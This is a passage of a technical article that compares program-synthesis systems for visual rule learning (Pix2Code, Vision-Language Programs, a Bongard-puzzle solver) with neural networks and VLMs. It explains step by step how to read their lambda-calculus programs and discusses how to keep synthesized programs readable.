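An algorithm called heap search then goes through the programs from most to least probable for ten seconds. Function calls can be nested to a depth of at most 4 for two datasets with simple rules and 6 for two with more complex logic. Ten seconds is enough to test many programs because the VLM has already described every image, so the search doesn't have to wait for the network.

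The system ranks programs by their accuracy on the support images and uses probability only to break ties. Unlike Pix2Code, it can therefore return a program that gets some images wrong. This is useful when perception is unreliable, because the system can still choose the right program after misreading an image. But if a misreading makes the right program fit only nineteen of the twenty images, a wrong program that happens to fit all twenty will still rank above it.

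### The Bongard solver: Python with adjustable thresholds

The system that Langenfeld and colleagues built for Bongard's puzzles first has a VLM propose rules in English. The VLM looks at the puzzle and proposes six rules after seeing the solutions to the three preceding puzzles. The system uses preceding puzzles because Bongard arranged his puzzles so that later ones build on earlier ones. The VLM proposes another six rules after seeing the solutions to three random puzzles. For each rule, it then writes five Python programs that detect the relevant shapes in an image and return "positive" or "negative". To help, the system shows it a worked example from a collection of programs for 59 Bongard puzzles, some handwritten and the others edited by the researchers.

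Many of these puzzles depend on a quantity with no natural cutoff. In puzzle 14, for example, the total length of the lines is large on one side and small on the other. The sample program for it measures the lines, divides their total length by the diagonal of the image, and compares the result with a threshold. A VLM can write this program easily, but it has no good way to guess the threshold. So it specifies a plausible range, and a method called Bayesian optimization searches that range. This method tries a value, records how many training images the program sorts correctly, and uses the results so far to choose the next value. It does this 15 times for each program. If the program still makes mistakes, the VLM revises it once, and the system fits the thresholds again.

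The images narrow a fitted threshold only to a range. Suppose the elongated shapes in a puzzle are all at least 2.1 times as long as they are wide, and the compact ones at most 1.4 times. Any threshold between 1.4 and 2.1 then gets a perfect score. The program will classify a new shape with a ratio of 1.7 as elongated or compact depending on which threshold the optimizer happened to try. Someone reading the program sees that threshold but not the range of others that would have worked equally well.

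### Pix2Code against a neural network

Wüst and colleagues compared Pix2Code with the neural network published alongside the CURI benchmark. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive test images and accuracy on negative ones. Four out of five test images are negative, so a program that always returned false would be right 80 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent.

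On RelKP, Pix2Code's lead of 30 points came mostly from its detector and disappeared when both systems received the true scene descriptions. The pattern was similar but smaller on CURI, where Pix2Code scored 71.54 percent and the network 66.68 when starting from images, compared with 74.16 and 73.73 when given true descriptions.

The program search learned new concepts about as well as the network did from the same information, but not better. That is still a good result for someone who wants readable rules, because they can have them without losing accuracy. It is weaker support for the claim that programs are a better way to learn visual concepts.

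CURI also has eight splits that test whether a system can handle new kinds of concepts. In the "intrinsic" split, for example, some pairs of properties, such as "green" and "metal", never occur together in the training concepts. In the "complexity" split, systems train on short concepts and are tested on longer ones.

| Split | Pix2Code, images | Network, images | Pix2Code, true descriptions | Network, true descriptions |
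|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 78.9 | 67.9 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Counting | 55.5 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Extrinsic | 78.3 | 72.6 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| Intrinsic | 87.4 | 67.9 | 87.5 | 78.2 |
| Binding (color) | 79.0 | 69.9 | 80.6 | 78.4 |
| Binding (shape) | 74.4 | 66.4 | 78.8 | 72.6 |
| Composition | 74.8 | 67.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| Complexity | 72.4 | 65.2 | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| Median | 76.6 | 67.7 | 78.7 | 75.4 |

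Wüst and colleagues see mostly the same trend with true descriptions as with images, but the difference between the medians shrinks from 8.8 points to 3.3, and the network wins on two splits instead of one. Pix2Code's remaining modest advantage fits the idea that programs are easier to recombine than network weights. Counting is the clear exception. Pix2Code has a `count` primitive, but the trained system rarely built a working counting rule from it.

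Programs have a much clearer advantage when the number of objects changes. Both systems learned from the original CURI scenes, which contain two to five objects, and received true descriptions throughout. On "all objects are cubes", Pix2Code scored 100 percent with five, eight and ten objects, as one would expect from a program built on `forall`. The network fell from 70 percent with five objects to 56 percent with ten, barely better than guessing.

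The other concept in this test was "all objects are metal and one is gray". One of Pix2Code's three training runs produced a program that fit the support images but expressed a different rule. Pix2Code averaged 100 percent with five objects and 89 percent with eight. The faulty program made no errors with five objects, so testing only with five would not have exposed it. With eight, it must have scored about 67 percent if the other two programs were perfect. The experiment covers only two concepts, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

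On COCO photographs, accuracy was 89 to 93 percent for four simple rules about dogs, cats and people, such as "there exists a dog or a cat", but 68 percent for "there are three persons". The trial did not include a neural system for comparison. These were training tasks, so it also did not measure how well a trained system would handle new concepts in photographs.

Training Pix2Code took about 13.5 hours, compared with 18 minutes for the network. Nearly nine of those hours went on learning to find programs.

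### Vision-Language Programs against plain VLMs

Wüst and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized VLMs on five datasets, with and without program search. Without it, the VLM generates a rule for the support images and then uses that rule to classify each test image. Program search raised every model's average accuracy across the datasets, by 5.5 to 13.5 points. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 25 model-dataset pairs and fell in the other 5. The largest drop was 7.8 points, for Kimi-VL on COCOLogic, where the model often produced scene descriptions that the system could not parse.

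Much of the average gain comes from CLEVR-Hans3, where gains range from 16 to 40 points. This dataset has only three tasks, and the plain VLMs scored about 50 percent on it, the level of guessing. Without it, the average gain is still 10.4 points for InternVL3-8B, but less than 3 points for each of the other four models. Gains that small are hard to interpret, because switching the VLMs from sampling to always choosing the most probable next word changed the whole system's average score by as much as 3.6 points.

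Some of the losses may come from errors in the data. Bongard-OpenWorld contains a puzzle about "tomato dishes" in which one pizza is a positive example and another, with visible tomatoes, is a negative test image. Wüst and colleagues suggest that a vague verbal rule can tolerate such mistakes, but that a program that fits the wrong labels exactly will fail on the test images.

To separate the effect of the search from that of the descriptions, the researchers gave each VLM the same symbolic descriptions that the program search uses and asked it to work out the rule in words. The VLMs averaged between 56 and 62 percent, no better than when they looked at the pictures, whereas program search on the same kind of descriptions averaged between 66 and 71 percent. (Qwen3-VL's result means little because it failed to finish its answer in more than 60 percent of cases.) Here, unlike in Pix2Code, the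 advantage does come from the search. But Pix2Code was compared with a network trained for exactly this kind of task, while these VLMs had no special training and had to reason about long lists of words.

The researchers also compared program search with models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer:

| System | COCOLogic | Tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
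| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 78.5% | 115,813 | 65.0% | 98,046 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning, plus programs | 81.8% | 17,404 | 68.3% | 8,058 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort, plus programs | 84.3% | 183,387 | 70.0% | 84,642 |

Each result comes from a single run. CLEVR-Hans3 has 60 test images, so the 3.3-point difference between the first two rows amounts to two images. The difference in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, is much more convincing, since program search without reasoning used between a twelfth and a sixth as many as GPT-5 did with high effort. Programs did not always score higher. On COCOLogic, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 81.8 percent, against 78.8 for the ordinary version with programs.

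### Did programs solve the Bongard puzzles?

Langenfeld and colleagues report that their system solved 51 of Bongard's puzzles (numbers 2 to 100), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the VLM it uses, solved 44 alone. With the weaker GPT-4o, the system solved 31, compared with 24 for GPT-4o alone. In an earlier study, people solved 47 on average, and the five best solvers averaged about 63.

A puzzle counted as solved only if two human raters both accepted the stated rule. They disagreed on about ten puzzles for the full system and nine for Claude alone, more than the seven puzzles that separate the two totals. Still, each rater scored the full system higher, one by nine puzzles and the other by six, so the improvement is probably real.

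It is less clear that the programs caused the difference. The full system proposed twelve rules per puzzle and kept the best, whereas Claude alone gave one answer. The full system also received solutions to other puzzles, which Claude alone did not. The researchers did not test a version with the extra guesses and solutions but no programs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the programs from the effects of those other advantages.

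A different test isolates the programs better by giving the system the correct rule and ten labelled images, then having it classify the remaining two. Claude reached 83.5 percent when reasoning in words, 82.1 percent with programs, and 86.5 percent when it used programs where they worked and words otherwise. Programs did better than words on spatial puzzles (79.2 percent compared with 74.4) and worse on puzzles about number (75.6 compared with 87.8), where the VLM often has to decide what counts as a separate part before it can count anything. With GPT-4o, programs did worse than words in every category. Programs help when the rule is easy to measure and the model is good at writing code.

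Bongard's solutions have been public for decades, so Claude may have remembered some of them. To check, the researchers swapped the positive and negative sides and found almost the same accuracy. But they did this only in the test that gives Claude the correct rule, where it doesn't need to remember the solution. The check therefore doesn't rule out memorization when Claude has to find the rule itself.

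### Newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are several generations old, but two studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that finding the rule is still difficult for newer models.

Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol on computer-generated Bongard-style puzzles. It chose the right rule from a list in 69 percent of puzzles built on the basic rules and in 84 percent of those that combined two or more rules in new ways. When it had to state the rule without a list, it succeeded in only 21 percent of the basic puzzles and 5 percent of the combined ones. A small language model graded these stated rules and agreed with human graders 94 percent of the time. The 6 percent error rate is as large as the 5 percent score, so that score is very rough, but grading errors could not explain the whole gap between choosing a rule and stating one.

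Writing code was much easier for GPT-6-Sol. When it received a rule in words and documentation for a set of drawing functions, about 85 percent of the scenes its programs drew obeyed the rule, or 83 percent for the new combinations. The researchers also had one of the smaller models they had trained infer the rule from the pictures and then write a program for it. On the familiar rules, 79 percent of its scenes were correct when it received the true rule, and 39 percent when it had to use the rule it had inferred. If a solver starts by guessing the rule in English, as Langenfeld's does, most of its errors are likely to come from the guess.

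*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tests rule learning in a game. The player sees one rendered scene that follows a hidden rule and one that doesn't, then proposes new scenes and predicts whether each will follow the rule. After a correct prediction, the player may guess the rule, and a wrong guess earns a counterexample. The game ends after 30 examples. A player wins only by stating a rule that is logically equivalent to the hidden one. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, used in three different ways, and for two other kinds of player:

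| Player | Games won | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra alone | 33.6% | 36.2% |
| Vision-Language Programs with Terra | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Terra proposing rules for a statistical method to weigh | 27.1% | 79.6% |
| Program search with made-to-measure vision and language | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| People (6 of the 28 games) | 73.3% | 53.9% |

Program search greatly improved Terra's predictions but barely changed how many games it won. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, adding programs halved the win rate, from 35.7 to 17.9 percent. The fourth player also searches for programs, but its vision network was trained on the game's own pieces, and its programming language has words for almost all the relations that the rules use. Its 92 percent shows that program search can solve this game when someone has prepared the symbols and the language well, and that this preparation is a large part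 of solving it.

Prediction accuracy was hardly related to winning games. The statistical method predicted labels best but won the fewest games, while people predicted correctly only about half the time and won almost three-quarters of their games. People may have chosen to test scenes whose label they were unsure of, which lowers their prediction score but teaches them more. Either way, a system can label images well without having found the rule, so test accuracy alone is poor evidence that a program expresses the intended concept.

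### When there is no single program to read

A program can both classify the images and explain the classification only if the system finds one. On CURI, Pix2Code found no program for 31 percent of the test concepts, or about 2,600 of 8,389. Wüst and colleagues scored each of these as a random guess, at 50 percent. The CURI score of 71.54 percent therefore includes many tasks with no program to read.

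The failure rate depends heavily on chance. In three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, 16, 36 and 41 percent of concepts went unsolved. An early discovery can enter the library and make later ones easier, so luck in the first rounds may have lasting effects. Poor perception explains little of the failure, since 28 percent of concepts went unsolved even when the system was given true scene descriptions. The failure rate was highest on the counting split, where the system found programs for only 16 of the 47 concepts on average.

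"Solved" means only that a program separated the 25 support images. On new images, the programs that Pix2Code found for CURI had an average accuracy of 81.75 percent, which rose only to 83.31 percent with true descriptions. If nearly all of the programs expressed the right concept, the second figure would be close to 100, so many must be wrong rules that happened to fit the support images. Someone who reads one of these rules learns what the system does but not what the concept is.

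Vision-Language Programs avoids leaving tasks unsolved by returning the best program it has found, even if it is imperfect. Readers therefore need to see both the program and its accuracy on the support images.

In the Bongard solver, the label may come from a vote among several programs. Suppose three programs for "elongated" are tied for the top score. One compares the height and width of an upright box around the shape, another compares the shape's area with that of a circle, and the third measures its longest and shortest axes. A thin diagonal bar fits in a square box, so the first program labels it compact, but the other two outvote it. Someone who read only the first program would predict the wrong label. A patient reader could still work out the label, because the vote is a fixed procedure, but they would have to follow several programs instead of one short rule.

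When no program is good enough, the combined system falls back on the VLM's reasoning in words. This fallback accounts for part of the system's higher accuracy, but the guarantee does not hold in those cases.

The 51 solved puzzles reflect the programs even less directly, because the system's answer to each puzzle is an English rule and the raters judged only that rule. The programs helped to choose among the twelve candidate rules, but a program can sort every image correctly without following the rule it was written for. For example, a program written for a rule about elongated shapes might measure area instead. The raters would then accept the rule without anyone having checked that the program follows it.

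## Reading a learned program step by step

Anyone who wants to know what rule Pix2Code has learned has to start from the text that the system prints. Wüst and colleagues give this example in their appendix:

```
(lambda (#(#(lambda (lambda (forall (lambda (eq? (index $2 $0) $1))))) 6 1) $0))
```

This program means "all objects are spheres", although nothing in it looks like "sphere" or "shape". Its logic is the same as the cyan program's, but it is hard to read because its format suits computers better than people.

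### The raw format

The format comes from DreamCoder, whose code Pix2Code adapts. According to *Software Architecture*, a guide to that code, DreamCoder's lambda expressions use *de Bruijn indices*, which are numbers that replace variable names. `$0` refers to the nearest lambda around it, `$1` to the next one out, and `$2` to the one beyond that. A lambda counts only if its brackets contain the variable.

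The sphere program has four lambdas. Numbering them from left to right gives:

| Variable | Its lambda | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| `$2` | second | the position to look in |
| `$0` next to `$2` | fourth | one object |
| `$1` | third | the value to look for |
| `$0` at the end | first | the whole scene |

The two `$0`s stand for different things. By the end of the program, the brackets of the three inner lambdas have closed, so the nearest lambda around the last `$0` is the outermost one. A sample program in the DreamCoder repository, which adds up a list of numbers, has the same feature:

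```
(lambda (fold $0 0 (lambda (lambda (+ $0 $1)))))
```

`fold` goes through a list and updates a running total. The `$0` after `fold` is the list, while the `$0` after `+` is the total so far.

*Lambda Calculus Notation with Nameless Dummies, a Tool for Automatic Formula Manipulation* (de Bruijn, 1972) introduced the notation, counting from 1 instead of 0. Software that substitutes one expression into another has to keep renaming variables, because two different variables may share a name, and using numbers instead of names avoids this. But de Bruijn did not claim that the numbers were very good for human readers, and wanted software to translate them back into names before anyone saw the output. Pix2Code's raw output still has the numbers.

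The `#` marks a function that the system learned and added to its library. According to the documentation for Stitch, a separate tool that finds reusable fragments in programs, the DreamCoder format prints the function's whole body after the `#`, while Stitch prints a short name such as `fn_0`. The sphere program has one learned function inside another. The inner one tests whether every object has a given value in a given position, and the outer one is the same test with 6 and 1 filled in.

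The marks make no difference to the result, but they do show what was in the library. The appendix contains two other raw programs, for "all objects are brown" and "all objects are cyan". Both use the same inner function as the sphere program. With `F` in place of its body, the three programs are:

```
spheres:  (lambda (#(#F 6 1) $0))
brown:    (lambda (#(#(#F 5) 2) $0))
cyan:     (lambda (#(#F 5) 7 $0))
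```

The library already contained complete functions for "all spheres" and "all brown". For cyan, it had only a function that checks whether every object has a given color, and the program supplied cyan's number, 7. All three checks run the same test with different numbers.

Numbers without a dollar sign are ordinary integers. Here 6 is the position of an object's shape in the scene description, and 1 is the code for a sphere.

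### From raw output to a rule in English

Start by deleting the `#` marks and the brackets that only grouped a learned function with its arguments:

```
(lambda ((lambda (lambda (forall (lambda (eq? (index $2 $0) $1))))) 6 1 $0))
```

Then give each lambda's input a name of its own, and replace every index with the name it refers to:

```
(λ (scene)
  ((λ (position value)
     (forall (λ (object) (eq? (index position object) value))))
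   6 1 scene))
```

Next, substitute the arguments. They go to the inputs in order, so `position` becomes 6 and `value` becomes 1. That leaves `scene`, although the function has only two named inputs. The explanation is that `forall` needs both a test and a list, and so far it has only a test. A function in this language can wait for a missing argument, so `forall` takes `scene` as its list:

```
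(λ (scene) (forall (λ (object) (eq? (index 6 object) 1)) scene))
```

It is safer to name the variables before substituting. What an index refers to depends on its position, so a `$0` that refers to the scene would refer to something else if it were moved inside another lambda. A name keeps its meaning as long as no other variable shares it.

The simplified program tests whether the number in position 6 is 1 for every object. In the table of codes, position 6 is the object's shape and 1 means sphere, so the rule is "all objects are spheres".

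Finally, run the rule by hand on a scene that should pass and one that should fail. Take these invented objects:

| Object | Numbers in the scene description | Position 6 | Equal to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small red rubber sphere | 24, 40, 46, 62, 0, 4, **1**, 0 | 1 | true |
| Large blue metal sphere | 70, 35, 121, 86, 1, 1, **1**, 1 | 1 | true |
| Small purple rubber cube | 130, 52, 152, 74, 0, 6, **0**, 0 | 0 | false |

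A scene with only the two spheres passes. Adding the cube makes `forall` return false, because one object now fails the test. The 6 in the program is a position and is unrelated to the 6 in the cube's description, which is the code for purple.

An empty scene also passes, because it contains no object to fail the test. CURI scenes always have at least two objects, so this would happen only if the detector missed all of them, and the program would then report that all objects are spheres.

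### A rule with two conditions

Wüst and colleagues print the program for "all objects are small and there exists a purple object" only in a more readable form, with names and words:

```
(λ (x)
  (and ((λ (y z) (forall (λ (u) (eq? (index y u) z)))) size small x)
       (exists (λ (v) ((λ (w a b) (eq? (index b w) a)) v purple color)) x)))
```

`and` joins two conditions, which can be simplified separately. The `forall` condition is the function from the sphere program, this time with "size" and "small". In the `exists` condition, `w` is the object, `a` is purple and `b` is color. After substitution, with the integer codes back in place, the program is

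```
(λ (x)
  (and (forall (λ (u) (eq? (index 4 u) 0)) x)
       (exists (λ (v) (eq? (index 5 v) 6)) x)))
```

Only three of the eight variables are left. A scene with a small gray cube and a small purple sphere meets both conditions, so it passes. If the sphere is large, it still satisfies `exists`, but `forall` fails, so the scene fails. If the sphere is small and red, `forall` holds but `exists` fails, so the scene fails again.

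### What "or" applies to

The program for "all objects are brown or all objects are cubes" simplifies in the same way:

```
(λ (x)
  (or (forall (λ (u) (eq? (index 6 u) 0)) x)
      (forall (λ (a) (eq? (index 5 a) 2)) x)))
```

It is tempting to shorten this to "all objects are cubes or brown", which most people would take to mean that each object is one or the other. That is a different rule, with the `or` inside a single `forall`:

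```
(λ (x)
  (forall (λ (u) (or (eq? (index 6 u) 0)
                     (eq? (index 5 u) 2))) x))
```

The two programs give different answers for a scene with a red cube and a brown sphere. The learned program returns false, because the objects are neither all cubes nor all brown. The other program returns true, because each object is either a cube or brown. If the support images include no such mixed scene, both programs fit them equally well.

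The part of a program that an `or` or an `and` applies to is its *scope*. Scope matters for only some combinations:

| | Two separate conditions | One condition on each object | Red cube and brown sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forall`, `or` | All are cubes, or all are brown | Each is a cube or brown | false / true |
| `forall`, `and` | All are cubes, and all are brown | Each is a brown cube | false / false |
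| `exists`, `or` | There is a cube, or there is a brown object | There is an object that is a cube or brown | true / true |
| `exists`, `and` | There is a cube, and there is a brown object | There is a brown cube | true / false |

In the two middle rows, the two versions agree on every possible scene. A reader can check the scope by finding the bracket that opens just before `or` or `and`, matching it to its closing bracket, and seeing whether the `forall` or `exists` is inside or outside that pair. Trying a mixed scene is a good second check.

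People also make mistakes when translating English into logic, even when the logic is simpler. Barker-Plummer, Dale and Cox, in *Using edit distance to analyse errors in a natural language to logic translation corpus*, collected 2.3 million student translations of English sentences into propositional logic, which has no `forall` or `exists`, and about 12 percent contained errors.

### What the readable version adds

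For the tables in their paper, Wüst and colleagues converted the raw programs into a more readable form and replaced integers with words, so only part of what the tables show comes from the programs themselves.

| Raw output | Readable version | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `$2`, `$0` | `y`, `u` | The program fixes what each variable refers to, but the letters are arbitrary |
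| `#(...)` | no mark | The readable version leaves out which parts came from the library |
| `6`, `1` | `shape`, `sphere` | A table of codes outside the program |

The readable version is easy to follow mostly because of the words, which add information. Naming the variables is purely mechanical and adds none. The same raw program would mean something different with another table. In RelKP, the flat dataset of triangles, squares and circles, shape code 1 stands for a square, so the sphere program would mean "all objects are squares" there if the positions are the same.

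Choosing the right word also requires knowing what each integer does in the program. In "there are three gray objects", the readable version turns a 0 into "gray" but leaves the 3 as a number, even though 3 is also the code for yellow.

Some programs would resist any such translation. The type system treats colors, shapes and counts all as integers, so this invented test is legal:

```
(eq? (index 5 u) (index 6 u))
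```

This test checks whether an object's color code equals its shape code, so it is true of gray cubes, blue spheres and brown cylinders. The test `(gt? (index 5 u) 3)` is also legal, and picks out red, green, purple and cyan objects because their codes are above 3. Either test could separate a small support set by accident. In words, the first would become "its color equals its shape", which sounds like nonsense even though the test is well defined.

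### Other common misreadings

The order of arguments is easy to get wrong because it is inconsistent. `map` takes a function and then a list, and `find` takes a value and then a list, but `fold` and `count` take the list first. Learned functions vary too. In the program about small and purple objects, one function takes "size small", with the attribute before its value, and the other takes "purple color", with the value first.

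Wüst and colleagues seem to have slipped on this themselves. They describe the following function as counting how often `y` occurs as a size:

```
(λ (x) (λ (y) (count (map (λ (z) (index 4 z)) y) x)))
```

In fact `y` is the list of objects, and `x` is the size that the function counts.

A reader can check the order by writing each argument next to the input that receives it and seeing whether the result makes sense. Someone who swapped the 6 and the 1 in the sphere program would get "the number in position 1 is 6". Position 1 holds the edge of a box, while the attributes are in positions 4 to 7. Both spheres in the earlier table would fail that test.

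An integer's meaning also depends on where it appears. A 1 can mean large, blue, sphere, metal, the second number in a row or the number one. The reader can tell which by finding the `index` that supplies the other side of the comparison. If that `index` reads position 5, the 1 means blue.

The table of codes may be incomplete or belong to a different experiment, so it is also worth checking. The main table in the Pix2Code appendix omits cyan, whose code appears only in a sample prompt for a language model. For one experiment, the researchers gave every attribute value its own code, so a 7 meant green instead of cyan. The table for that experiment lists 9 for both cyan and cube. This is probably a misprint, since fifteen values need the codes 0 to 14 and the table stops at 13.

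Counting rules invite confusion between "at least" and "exactly". One learned program contains this:

```
(λ (x)
  (gt? ((λ (y) (count (map (λ (z) ((λ (u v) (index u v)) color z)) y))) x blue)
       2))
```

The function `(λ (u v) (index u v))` does nothing that `index` does not already do, so a reader can replace it with `index`. What remains is

```
(λ (x) (gt? (count (map (λ (z) (index color z)) x) blue) 2))
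```

`map` turns the scene into a list of colors, such as blue, gray, blue, blue. `count` finds three blues, and `gt?` checks that three is greater than two. The rule is therefore "there are at least three blue objects". The DSL has no primitive for "at least", so the program uses a 2 where the English has a 3.

The program for "there are three gray objects" counts the same way but compares the result with 3 using `eq?`, so it means exactly three. A scene with four gray objects fails, although many people would say it contains three. A quick way to check any counting rule is to run it on a scene with one more object than the English version states.

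### How readable is the result?

Wüst and colleagues acknowledge that lambda expressions may be hard for novices, but argue that the programs have "a straightforward reading procedure" because every variable and operation has a definite meaning. The examples support this, since each step has only one correct result and a computer could do most of the steps. But a program can have such a procedure and still be hard to take in. Cook (2021), in *More readable lambda calculus*, remarks that people execute this notation in their heads more than they read it, and that few can recognize what an expression represents when it is longer than a few characters.

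The Pix2Code paper is not entirely consistent about how readable long programs are. Its introduction cites earlier work for the claim that even the longest programs are readable, but its conclusion calls lambda expressions unnatural and warns that complex programs can become deeply nested.

The published examples are also easier to read than what a user would often face. All seven programs in the paper's main table classify every CURI test scene correctly, and the table lists the intended concept beside each one. Many of the other programs Pix2Code found for CURI express a rule nobody intended. A reader then has no familiar phrase to work toward and has to trust the steps, even when they lead to something as odd as a color code that equals a shape code.

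## Keeping long programs readable

The programs in the previous section were a few lines long once simplified. Programs for rules that involve several objects often stay long, and a reader can follow every step of one and still lose track of what it tests.

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, describe two ways programmers read code. A bottom-up reader works out what the small pieces mean and combines them. A top-down reader guesses what the code is for and checks the guess against the text, which is more efficient. Readers also rely on chunking, or grouping several items into one unit that takes up less working memory.

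A long program has more pieces to group, and a nested one makes the reader hold an unfinished expression in mind while working on another inside it. In `(gt? (count (map (λ (z) (index color z)) x) blue) 2)`, which tests for "at least three blue objects", the reader must get through the whole `count` expression before reaching the 2 that `gt?` compares it with. The reader must also keep track of variables, which is harder when their values appear late. The sphere program introduces a position and a value near its start but supplies the 6 and the 1 only near its end. Names such as `y` and `u` also don't help a top-down reader guess what the variables stand for.

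### Six objects and fifteen conditions

One of the patterns behind RelKP, the dataset of flat shapes, shows how quickly a simple idea can become hard to read. It concerns three pairs of objects. Wüst and colleagues give it as a logical formula, which in shortened form is

```
There are objects x1, x2, y1, y2, z1, z2 such that
  x1 ≠ x2, x1 ≠ y1, x1 ≠ y2, ...        (15 conditions)
  x1 and x2: same shape, same color
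  y1 and y2: same shape, different color
  z1 and z2: different shape or different color
```

The fifteen conditions only establish that the six objects are distinct. They are necessary because two variables can refer to the same object. Without x1 ≠ x2, a single red triangle could be both members of the first pair, since it has the same shape and color as itself.

In general, n objects need

n(n − 1)/2

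such conditions. Each object must differ from the n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Six objects need 15 conditions, eight need 28 and ten need 45. The conditions on shape and color grow much more slowly, by two for each new pair. In the formula above, only six of the 21 conditions are about what the objects look like.

A primitive called `distinct` could replace all fifteen with `(distinct x1 x2 y1 y2 z1 z2)`. The reader would still have six variables to keep apart. A primitive designed for pairs does better. Suppose `disjoint_pairs` takes a scene and three tests, and returns true if the scene contains three pairs with no object in common, one pair for each test:

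```
(disjoint_pairs scene
  (λ (a b) (and (same_shape a b) (same_color a b)))
  (λ (a b) (and (same_shape a b) (not (same_color a b))))
  (λ (a b) (not (and (same_shape a b) (same_color a b)))))
```

Each line now has only two variables, and a reader can finish one line before starting the next. But readers have to learn that the pairs cannot overlap, and a rule about groups of three would need another primitive.

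The new primitive shortens the text but does not reduce the work of applying it. There are 15 ways to choose the first pair from six objects, then 6 ways to choose the second, and the last two objects form the third. A person checking a scene by hand may have to try all 90 arrangements before concluding that none fits.

The formula also shows how easy it is to miss mistakes in this notation. Wüst and colleagues describe the second pair as having the same shape and the same color, but the formula requires different colors. For example, a scene with two red triangles, a blue square, a yellow square, a red circle and a blue triangle satisfies the formula, with the squares as the second pair. But it doesn't fit the description, because only the red triangles match in both shape and color.

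Shorter formulas can contain such slips too. A much shorter one in the same appendix, for "one object is a red triangle", can never be true as printed, because it requires every object in the scene, including the red triangle itself, to differ from the red triangle.

### What the "longest programs" claim rests on

In the introduction to the Pix2Code paper, Wüst and colleagues write that "even the longest programs are readable for human users" and that programs therefore inherently offer a form of interpretability. They cite a paper on a very different kind of program, *FlashFill++* (2023), in which Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues describe a Microsoft system that learns from examples how to transform text. Given the name "David Walker", the number "623179" and the desired result "D-6231#walker", it writes a program that does the same for other names and numbers.

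An older system, FlashFill, solves this task with Python code full of regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, and variables with names like `computed_value_0_83`. FlashFill++ gets the last name with

```
s3 = i1.split(" ")[1].lower()
```

This line splits the full name at the space, takes the second part and puts it in lower case. Cambronero and colleagues then had Codex, an early code-writing language model from OpenAI, choose better variable names:

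```
last_name = name.split(" ")[1].lower()
```

A survey compared the three versions on ten tasks. For the first five, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that FlashFill++ code was more readable than FlashFill code, and that the renamed code was more readable still. For the other five, they rated how similar each version was to code they would write themselves. The labels A, B and C hid which system had produced each version.

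Most participants found FlashFill++'s code more readable than FlashFill's, and most at least somewhat agreed that renaming improved it further. They strongly disagreed that FlashFill's code resembled their own. Renaming made FlashFill++'s code seem more like their own in all five tasks.

These ratings measure preference. Participants did not have to predict what a program would do with a new name, so they could prefer a version and still misunderstand it. In the first five tasks, both statements also favored the newer version, which can inflate agreement. The researchers were more likely to sample tasks with more variables to rename, so renaming may help less on a typical task.

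The survey gives even less support to a claim about the longest programs. On average, FlashFill++ produces Python that is 76 percent shorter than FlashFill's and uses 83 percent fewer functions, and people preferred the shorter code. FlashFill's code was also synthesized automatically, and one participant called it "a mess". The paper reports that FlashFill++ can find deep programs, including one of depth 24, but it does not break down the readability ratings by depth or length.

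So the citation supports the narrower claim that people who read Python prefer synthesized code that is short, uses familiar functions and has meaningful names. It offers no evidence about lambda expressions or rules for images. It also counts against the idea that programs are inherently readable, because Cambronero and colleagues had to redesign their language to get readable results. They note in their introduction that users want programs close to the ones they would write by hand, and that large languages let a system combine functions in unintuitive ways.

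### Designing the language for its readers

Designers of program-synthesis systems usually keep the language small so that the search has fewer options. FlashFill has only three functions that work directly on text. It extracts part of a text by finding a start and an end position, often using a pair of regular expressions for each. This can extract any piece of text, but the resulting program looks nothing like what a programmer would write.

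FlashFill++ has more than 40 functions, 25 of them for text. Many are redundant, since a program could do the same job, such as splitting a name at the space, with the older functions. They are included because people use them.

A larger language makes the search harder, so the designers ranked the alternatives. The system first tries to split a text, and tries slicing it by position only if splitting yields no program. When Cambronero and colleagues removed this ranking, average search time rose from 229 to 361 milliseconds. But with the ranking, if a split program fits the examples by accident, the system won't search for the intended slice.

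Pix2Code's language was adapted from one for processing lists, and it shows. It has `fold`, `cons`, `car` and `cdr`, but nothing for "at least". Adding an `at_least` primitive would turn the blue-objects test into

```
(at_least 3 color blue x)
```

This has five symbols instead of nine, and the number in the program matches the number in the English rule. But a designer can add such primitives only for concepts that seem likely to come up. A learner with a primitive for "at least three" and none for "an even number" would produce readable programs for the first kind of concept and awkward ones, or none, for the second.

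### Preferring short and shallow programs

A cheaper remedy is to leave the language alone and have the search prefer short programs. This helps when the longer program contains steps that do nothing. It backfires when the shortest program depends on a coincidence. The test `(gt? (index 5 u) 3)` from the previous section, which picks out four colors only because of their codes, has five symbols. Writing the four colors out takes 23:

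```
(or (eq? (index 5 u) 4)
    (or (eq? (index 5 u) 5)
        (or (eq? (index 5 u) 6)
            (eq? (index 5 u) 7))))
```

Anyone can read the long version as "red, green, purple or cyan" once words replace the codes, while the short version would become "color greater than yellow".

Some systems use a more elaborate measure than length. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, searched for Python programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. Their search balanced accurate predictions against Halstead effort, a formula from software engineering that is supposed to estimate how long a program takes to understand and write. It depends on four counts. If a program has n₁ different operators and n₂ different operands, which occur N₁ and N₂ times in total, then

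effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂).

For the two color tests, with functions as operators and everything else as operands, the counts are:

| Test | n₁ | n₂ | N₁ | N₂ | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code greater than 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
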